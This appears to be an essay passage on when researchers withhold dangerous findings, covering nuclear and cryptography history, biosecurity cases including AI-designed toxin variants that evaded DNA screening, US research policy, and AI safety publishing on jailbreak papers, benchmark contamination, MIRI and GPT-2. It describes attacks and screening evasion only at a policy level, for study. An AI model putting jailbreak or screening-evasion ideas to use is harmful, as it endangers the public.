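The secret may not have mattered much anyway. *Atomic Secrecy*, an article in the same magazine, argued that countries without the hydrogen bomb lacked scientific and industrial capacity rather than a secret. The magazine had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers. A country also needs a working fission bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb.

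*A tale of openness and secrecy*, an article in *Physics Today*, describes a similar problem that American officials faced in early 1946, when physicists submitted a book on fission to a publisher. The physicists said that any physicist could work out its contents from the government's official history and the recent literature. Restricting one author does little if many other people can draw the same conclusions from published work.

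### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the world's advanced work on codes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reads other countries' messages, so the spread of better codes abroad would make its work harder. But banks and other businesses were beginning to send valuable data between computers and needed codes that criminals couldn't break.

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical system of this kind, now called RSA after their initials. They offered to mail a report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

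In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was organising a conference on cryptography. He warned that discussing the subject with foreigners could break the arms-export rules. MIT stopped sending out the report for several months while its lawyers considered the issue. Hellman gave his students' conference talks himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could more easily defend a professor.

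In 1978 the government also put secrecy orders on two patent applications at the NSA's request. One came from George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and the other from a group that had designed a cheap voice scrambler. An inventor who ignores such an order can go to prison. Both orders attracted bad publicity, and the government lifted them within months. That same year, the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using the arms-export rules to block academic papers would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

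The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended voluntary review, in which authors could send the NSA a manuscript before publication and the agency could ask for changes. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could publish even if the agency objected. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary review would harm research and that the NSA had not shown it was necessary.

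Some authors took part in the arrangement, but others ignored it, and review created a new way for papers to leak. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. When the agency objected, Xerox agreed not to publish it. Copies had already gone to outside reviewers, however, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who put it on the internet.

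James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the basic idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of what became RSA. Until 1997, GCHQ shared this work only with its allies and others in the intelligence world. It kept the secret well, but American researchers published the same ideas only a few years after Ellis and Cocks had them. GCHQ made little practical use of its head start, and the Americans received the patents and most of the credit.

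Another secret, a powerful way of attacking codes now called differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer. IBM researchers found it in 1974 while designing a code for the US government. They strengthened their code against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in Israel and published it around 1990. The NSA had perhaps sixteen years to use a method that most code designers didn't know about. During that time, companies elsewhere designed codes that the method could break, and their customers trusted those codes.

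Public research won partly because nobody can tell whether a cipher is safe by using it. Customers have more reason to trust a cipher if many skilled people have tried and failed to break it and have published their attempts. Foreign researchers were also beyond the NSA's reach, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to competitors because of export limits. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code can count as protected speech, and in 2000 the government lifted most of its export limits on encryption. The amount of intelligence the United States lost as a result is secret, so outsiders can see the benefits of publication more easily than the harms.

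### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made altered versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve that ability in nature and which changes surveillance laboratories should look for.

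That December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print only the general findings. The board could not enforce this, but the editors agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year.

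Officials found no workable way to share the details selectively. Hundreds of public health workers in many countries could claim a good reason to see them, and each additional copy would make a leak more likely. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than a redacted version.

The board changed its advice at the end of March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing from the researchers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly in ferrets than early reports had suggested, and that the results might help surveillance. The government had also just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting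 to produce the result they wanted.

Kawaoka's paper came out in May. Fouchier's followed in June, after the Dutch government made him obtain an export licence. The details had stayed out of print for about six months after the board's first decision, but the main finding had been public since September 2011, when Fouchier described it at a conference in Malta. The dispute then made the experiment one of the most famous in virology.

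There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because few people have both the skill and the wish to misuse them. The delay led to clearer manuscripts and a government policy, but vaccines and treatments for bird flu were much the same in June as in December.

### A withheld toxin sequence

Stephen Arnon and colleagues at California's public health department reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick baby in 2013. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat victims with antitoxins made for particular types. The team's tests suggested existing antitoxins would not work well against the new one. After consulting federal officials, the team and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold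 until a treatment existed.

Other government scientists then tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence became public about a year after the first papers. The restriction was narrow, because doctors could still learn that the toxin existed and what illness it caused, and the team had a clear condition for ending it.

But the condition rested on a mistake, because the treatment already existed. Specialists with access to the sequence might have noticed sooner that the toxin closely resembled known types, so withholding the sequence may have prolonged the false alarm. A year's delay was a reasonable precaution given the evidence the team had. Withholding the sequence would have been a much worse policy if nobody outside the team had been able to test the toxin.

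### AI-designed proteins

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known ones. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI protein-design tools could produce variants that would keep a toxin's function but look different enough to pass this screening.

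Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, designed tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer. Biosecurity screening programs missed many of them. The researchers privately told government officials and the programs' developers, and worked with the developers to improve the programs. The improved versions caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

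The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the work began. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds the riskiest data and code. Applicants must explain who they are and why they want the material, and the organisation releases it in tiers according to the danger. In 2012, officials could not find a workable way to share withheld flu research with the people who needed it. This system provides one, at least for a small group of specialists, but flu surveillance involved far more people who might need the details.

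The delay gave a few developers time to repair the screening software that many DNA suppliers use. It can't help with suppliers that don't screen their orders, and the repaired programs still miss some variants. Attackers can also learn from the team's warning that screening has had this weakness. The researchers presumably thought they couldn't persuade suppliers to update their software, or governments to care, without disclosing that the weakness existed.

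Some advocates of screening want to keep its weak points private as a matter of policy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) include "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for the funder Sentinel Bio, so that an attacker can't easily tell which supplier would let a dangerous order through. Such ambiguity makes sense for the results of tests on individual companies. It is harder to achieve when a rule tells buyers which suppliers are safe, since a public list of approved companies also shows which ones are not on it.

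### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against research to create mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet completed. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The group feared that immune systems might not recognise it and that natural predators couldn't control it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants.

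The group included researchers who had hoped to build mirror cells. They thought this was at least a decade away. They asked scientists not to attempt it, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which might be useful as drugs.

They also published a technical report of about 300 pages on the dangers. The report draws attention to a possible weapon, but they could hardly have asked a whole field to stop without giving a reason. The project was so difficult that a lone attacker could do little with the warning, while other scientists could use it to check the argument or decide to work on something else. Because the group spoke up early, there were no instructions to withhold. It is too soon to tell whether their request has worked, and a laboratory anywhere could ignore it.

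### US policy since May 2025

The US government has also moved towards stopping dangerous biological research before it produces results. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued notices that May and June to carry out the order, and lists them in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

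A permanent policy followed more than a year later. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The policy also bans federal funding for biological research in countries the government designates as a concern.

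The policy requires researchers to consider information hazards among the harms to society. An experiment could therefore fall under it because of what people would learn from its results, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

Researchers who think their project might produce one of the seven outcomes must tell their institution. A committee of at least five people at the institution weighs the risks and benefits and, if an agency is considering the project for funding, prepares a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. A new national review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers who get a dangerous result unexpectedly must stop and report it within 24 hours. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work carries no such risk. For violations, an institution can lose its current funding and up to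 five years of eligibility for more.

The policy contains much less about publication. Journals "should consider" special review for papers on risky experiments, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. These provisions don't give the government a general power to censor finished papers. The main decision comes before the experiment, when the researchers don't yet have a discovery to give up.

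In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit ban on such research. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government would now refuse to fund such experiments.

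The policy replaces four earlier ones, including one the government issued during the bird flu dispute. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it also replaces lists of particular pathogens with a judgement of risk that can apply to any biological agent. A list misses new dangers, but researchers can easily tell whether their pathogen is on it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. A cautious university may stop harmless work as well, because it could lose funding for five years.

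Some specialists object to the ban itself. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports their fear that losing carefully regulated experiments will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy allows work on vaccines and treatments, but the experiments most useful for predicting how a virus might change may be those that come closest to the forbidden outcomes.

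The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and extending it to them would need a new law. Universities that take federal money for biology must still report risky projects that others pay for. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, so a study like Wittmann's, which produced only data, would probably be exempt. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of barring funds for it.

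The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension from 2025 remains in force until the guidance and the review bodies exist. The NIH is also revising its laboratory safety rules. In August, NIH (2026) opened a draft for comment that would replace guidelines nearly 50 years old and would cover all biological hazards instead of only altered genetic material.

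#### Rules for synthetic DNA

The executive order also called for new rules on synthetic DNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the previous rules, which already required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened orders. In October 2026, the screening standard was due to change from checking whether a sequence resembles a known danger to checking what the sequence does. Shortly before then, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

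The White House issued a replacement on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, explains that recipients of federal money for biology will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check who their customers are and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software by trying to get dangerous orders past it. Laboratory machines that print DNA will also have to block jobs that approved software hasn't cleared. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

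The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit that published this analysis, wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, because a private customer can still buy from one that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, reports similar reservations from several scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but a determined person could still get around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it leaves existing machines in use. Others doubted that the standards institute would get enough money for the work.

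These rules make leaked knowledge less dangerous, because someone who has read a risky paper still needs materials. If screening works well, biologists can publish more. The usual argument for secrecy is the reverse, that researchers withhold a result because no defence exists.

### When delay helped

| Case | What the people withholding it were waiting for | Who else could produce it | Apparent effect of the delay |
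|---|---|---|---|
| Fission neutrons, 1939 | No fixed date | A rival team, within days | Almost none |
| Graphite, 1940 | The end of the war | German scientists, who got it wrong | Kept a shortcut from Germany, but also from allies |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Nothing | Amateurs using public sources | Made the article more famous |
| Public-key cryptography, 1970s | Nothing | Academics, within a few years | Little benefit to GCHQ |
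| Bird flu details, 2011–12 | A way to share them selectively | Few laboratories | Clearer papers but no new defence |
| Botulinum sequence, 2013 | A working antitoxin | Laboratories with the same sample | A cheap precaution against a danger that proved smaller |
| AI-designed proteins, 2023–25 | Repairs to screening software | Anyone skilled with similar tools | Time to make the repairs |

Delay worked best when the people withholding a result knew what they were waiting for. Wittmann's team could publish once a few software developers had acted, but the bird flu board was waiting for a sharing system that nobody knew how to build. An end point also makes it easier to persuade authors to withhold a paper, since they may accept a delay more readily than never publishing.

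The success of withholding results also depended on how many people could make the discovery independently. Joliot's refusal alone ended the 1939 pact. Breit's committee had fewer people to persuade, and the measurement it protected was so difficult that a well-equipped rival got it wrong. Morland and the academic cryptographers did not need anyone to give them secrets, so better security at government laboratories would not have stopped them.

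The effect on defenders varied just as much. Very few people needed the graphite figure to protect themselves, but almost every business with a computer could use good codes. When there are that many defenders, sharing a result only with them soon amounts to publishing it, and withholding it leaves most of them exposed.

None of these cases clearly shows that withholding a result prevented an attack. The graphite figure comes closest, but historians still disagree about the effect of withholding it. There is better evidence for modest benefits, such as repaired software and corrected manuscripts, which came from delays of several months to about two years.

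## What AI researchers publish and hold back

Most of the physicists and biologists who withheld results knew their work was dangerous, but AI safety researchers may not, because a paper meant to make AI safer can also do unintended harm. It may give attackers instructions or help companies build stronger models. If it includes a test, the answers may end up in the training data of later models.

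### Safety methods that make models stronger

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it very helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more helpful. People choose the better of two answers, many times over, and researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

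Safety researchers wanted a way to teach models things that nobody can write as a formula, such as what counts as an honest answer. A model that does what people want is also a better product. OpenAI used one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in an online essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. He also thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, and that someone would have developed it anyway. He added that avoiding it might backfire, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then catch up abruptly.

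A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. He and Christiano disagreed about how to read a comparison between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano thought the RLHF model was only modestly better. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its easy chat format and to several years of progress that the public hadn't noticed. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically at its launch in early 2023 that he considered it commercially useless. But the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was an outsider's guess, and the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways.

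Christiano and the critic were closer on the size of the effect. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano found that plausible, and guessed that an increase of this size would take one or two weeks off the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The critic thought the effect was larger, because he expected much of the new money to go to companies trying to build AGI. These figures are guesses, since neither of them measured anything.

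Some argue that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. If others would have done the work just as soon, publishing it did little harm, but also little good. The value of publishing it depends on whether safety researchers learned more from having RLHF early than AI companies gained from it.

It would help to measure how much a safety method improves a model's general abilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined a related question, whether more capable models also do better on tests that are supposed to measure safety. It combined the scores of dozens of chat models on general tests into a single measure of capability, which accounted for around 70 percent of the differences in performance. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, so a company could raise its safety score simply by training a larger model.

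This is good evidence that some safety tests measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how much any safety paper speeds up AI development. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the paper's method, compare the results on general tests, and estimate how many developers adopted the method because of the paper. Estimating adoption is much harder, since companies rarely explain where their methods came from.

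A method can also be risky because it gives people better control of a model. A technique that makes a model reliably follow its owner's wishes will work equally well for an owner who wants to censor or deceive people. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The paper still supports continuing the research, arguing that poorly aligned models have already harmed people and that the danger will grow as AI systems act with less human supervision.

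*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests looking for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a model's behaviour. It also proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method could help malicious users. This would take little effort, but researchers would be judging their own work and might soon fall back on a standard paragraph.

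### Attack papers as instructions

Researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to bypass, or jailbreak, them. Other researchers need enough detail to reproduce a successful attack, but the same detail lets anyone else use it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing exact prompts, reusable templates or procedures for rewriting prompts can make misuse easier. A template is probably more dangerous than a single prompt, because people can adapt it to many requests.

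Researchers have good reasons to give a developer the full details of such tricks, but those reasons don't require them to tell everyone else. The case against worrying is that attackers already share these tricks with one another, and that a developer can repair a model that runs on its own servers. A company may also ignore a vague warning, while a working demonstration is hard to dismiss.

Telling the developer about a flaw first works only if the developer is prepared to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 64 percent had a channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI. The companies that make the underlying models were the most likely to mention AI-specific flaws, which is reassuring because they can often fix a problem for many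 products at once. Companies that build applications on those models often had only a generic policy.

### Published tests that stop working

AI companies collect much of their training text from the internet. If researchers put a test online, its questions and answers may end up in that text, and later models may memorise them. Researchers call this contamination.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of a test and can correctly answer a share *a* of questions it has never seen. Its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. If it has memorised a fifth of the test and can answer half of new questions, its expected score is 60 percent instead of 50.

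Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the test instead measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, having seen those requests in training can make the model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse them but not similar ones. The second error is worse, since it could lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards.

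The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that AI capability evaluations often do not replicate on new data. Contamination is one possible reason, though models can also be sensitive to small changes in a question's wording.

Some researchers think contamination is manageable. Test writers can include a unique string of characters so that developers can find the test in their training data and remove it. They can also keep some questions private or write new ones regularly. But filtering for the string will miss a translation of the test or a discussion that quotes its answers, and it only works if developers choose to do it. Private questions give better protection, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and anyone who runs them on a company's servers reveals them to that company.

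*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* explains that publishing more of a test makes it harder to establish that a model wasn't trained on it. It recommends publishing overall results and showing the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Researchers therefore have a reason to withhold even harmless questions, so a secret test doesn't necessarily contain anything dangerous.

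### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication had a specific safety benefit.

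In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its executive director, gave the reasons for delaying publication. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how an intelligent system pursues goals, and he couldn't predict what else the answers might lead to. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large an error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery about AI would be safe to publish. Or they might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though programmers can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A discovery like that might not be safe to publish. It could take years to learn which comparison was right, so Soares thought long delays were justified.

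He also reported that researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they feared the ideas might help people build more powerful AI. The researchers said they could think more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Secrecy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers later. This claim rests on what MIRI's staff said about themselves.

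Some of the other reasons had little to do with danger. Soares thought explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took too much time, and that few outsiders would find them useful. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought other researchers would at least learn from the policy what happened when an organisation withheld its research. They have learned less than he may have hoped. In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a new basis for AI that people could align, one that didn't rely on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares didn't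 know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly.

By early 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research. During its 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and asked for a list of what it had produced. A MIRI employee replied that the donor was overstating the role of secrecy, and that MIRI avoided detailed accounts mainly to stay flexible. Speaking personally, the employee said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought highly of MIRI's work on the theory of agents, much of which it had published.

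We can't conclude that secrecy made MIRI's research fail, since plenty of open research fails too. But others can find out what a failed open project tried and avoid repeating it, whereas MIRI left them only a few sentences to learn from. We also can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from people who would misuse it, because a project that produced so little may have had little to hide.

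### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest version. According to Packt Hub, it also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles or to produce fake posts and phishing messages in bulk. It also wanted to give other researchers and governments time to discuss the risks.

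OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The size of a model is usually given in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available | Compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 1 |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August | 774 million | 6.2 times |
| November | 1.558 billion | 12.6 times |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits before releasing each larger model. OpenAI also shared models with outside researchers. With its August update, *GPT-2* (2019), it released a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models in the same way. OpenAI warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change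 its plan to release the largest model.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised the complaints of many academics, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract publicity. If they were right about the model, withholding it protected nobody, but in February nobody outside OpenAI could test the full version to check.

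That August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the largest model. They estimated that anyone could repeat the work with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's paper had explained the design well enough for them to copy it, so withholding the weights delayed a copy by about six months.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing but had found no sign that they had done so. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could build such a model themselves. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but releasing the full model let researchers train better detectors on its output.

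We can't tell from the lack of known misuse whether the delay was worthwhile. Perhaps the model was never very dangerous, or the people who might have misused it had lost interest by November. Some may have misused it without anyone noticing. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan partly to give developers of future models a complete example of a staged release.

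### What companies withhold now

OpenAI explained its method for GPT-2 but held back the finished model. Leading companies now often let the public use a finished model without publishing the method. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

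Companies publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. For chemical and biological risks, a card usually describes each test in general terms and gives a score or a conclusion, but leaves out the most hazardous questions and answers. Uplift tests compare how well people do a task with AI and with existing technology. Their details are often confidential when they involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In cyber tests, companies may describe what a model achieved but hold back the details of any real flaw it found until it is fixed.

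Results from tests of nuclear risks are the most closely guarded. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration for these tests and did not publish the results. Anthropic's current safety policy, in force since February 2026, commits it to regular Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. The public versions can leave out sensitive passages.

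Readers of these documents can learn what a company concluded but usually can't check the conclusion. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups with weapons work. A biologist would need to see the model's answers to test that judgement, and those answers are what Anthropic has most reason to withhold.

Companies share some of this material with one another. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in models and dangerous capabilities. This lets one company warn the others about a flaw without revealing it to attackers. The agreement doesn't help developers or academics outside the group, and the public can't see how much the members share.

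Some researchers want more levels between full publication and secrecy. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed risk models, which set out the steps by which AI could cause harm and estimate how likely those steps are. They favoured publishing the general lessons and sharing detailed scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. Some thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. Participants also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk early, since a company that expects to be sued has good reason to keep quiet.

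*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out similar choices for reviews by outside evaluators. At one extreme, nobody tells the public that a review took place. An intermediate option would let the company block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. The public would then know that findings existed, which might discourage the company from suppressing them.

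### California's SB 53

Until recently, companies decided for themselves what to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has limited that freedom since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They include the risk of a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators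 took part. The law doesn't require developers to publish test questions, model answers or training methods.

A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

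The requirement to explain redactions is useful because it lets readers see that something was left out. But a company can cite both trade secrets and public safety for the same passage, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more. The attorney general could investigate, but the office would need some reason to suspect a particular redaction. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

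### Safety or commerce

If companies kept secrets mainly for safety, we would expect them to withhold details that help attackers but publish results that are only embarrassing. Companies with mainly commercial motives would instead hide profitable methods and unflattering results, even harmless ones.

The clearest evidence about Google DeepMind comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report based on interviews with current and former researchers. They said the company had made it harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said it had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad compared with rivals. It also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like an attack on OpenAI.

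A person close to DeepMind disputed the last claim, saying it regularly published such work after giving the affected company time to respond. DeepMind said its updated policies would preserve its researchers' ability to publish. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and may have resented losing papers that would have helped their careers. But if their account is right, safety doesn't explain the decision about Gemini, since an unfavourable comparison is of very little use to an attacker.

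The embargo protects DeepMind's lead, but Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that keeping methods private can also improve safety. If fewer companies can build the most powerful models, the leaders may feel less pressure to cut corners. This argument serves the leading companies' own interests, and Wasil and colleagues note that it works only if those companies are reasonably responsible.

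Former OpenAI staff have complained about limits on publishing safety research. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial, but did not address the complaint about publication. This is one person's account, and Kokotajlo had left because he had lost confidence in the company.

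Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding the details of GPT-4, although he expected that to change. But OpenAI had said in its 2018 charter, when it was still a non-profit with no commercial product, that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. MIRI had no product to protect either, so commercial motives can't explain all the secrecy in the field.

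Commercial interests can also push companies to publish too much. Wasil and colleagues point out that papers attract investors and talented staff. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 probably helped others build similar models by drawing attention to the approach and revealing how it worked. Commercial interests may therefore lead a company to publish an exciting result that would have been safer to withhold, or to hold back a dull or embarrassing one that the public needs.

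The evidence suggests that safety is the main reason for withholding weapons-related test material, which has little commercial value. Commercial interests probably explain most of the secrecy about training methods, even where it also has some safety benefit. Unflattering safety results are the most worrying, because companies have a strong motive to hide them and outsiders often don't know they exist.

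### Proposed rules for safety papers

Navaie tries to separate evidence about a system's safety from the means of building or attacking it. He compares AI developers to drug companies, which don't publish how they make a drug but do publish trial plans and data on side effects. An AI company could similarly publish how it planned a test, how often the model failed and how uncertain the result was, while withholding the prompts and weights.

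He would ask for more evidence when more depends on a claim. An exploratory paper would only have to label its guesses, keep a basic record of what remains uncertain and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet all of his standards, unless the authors documented an exception for an information hazard. In his small pilot, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met his standard for openness. Researchers seem more willing to admit weaknesses in general terms than to release the material others would need to find them.

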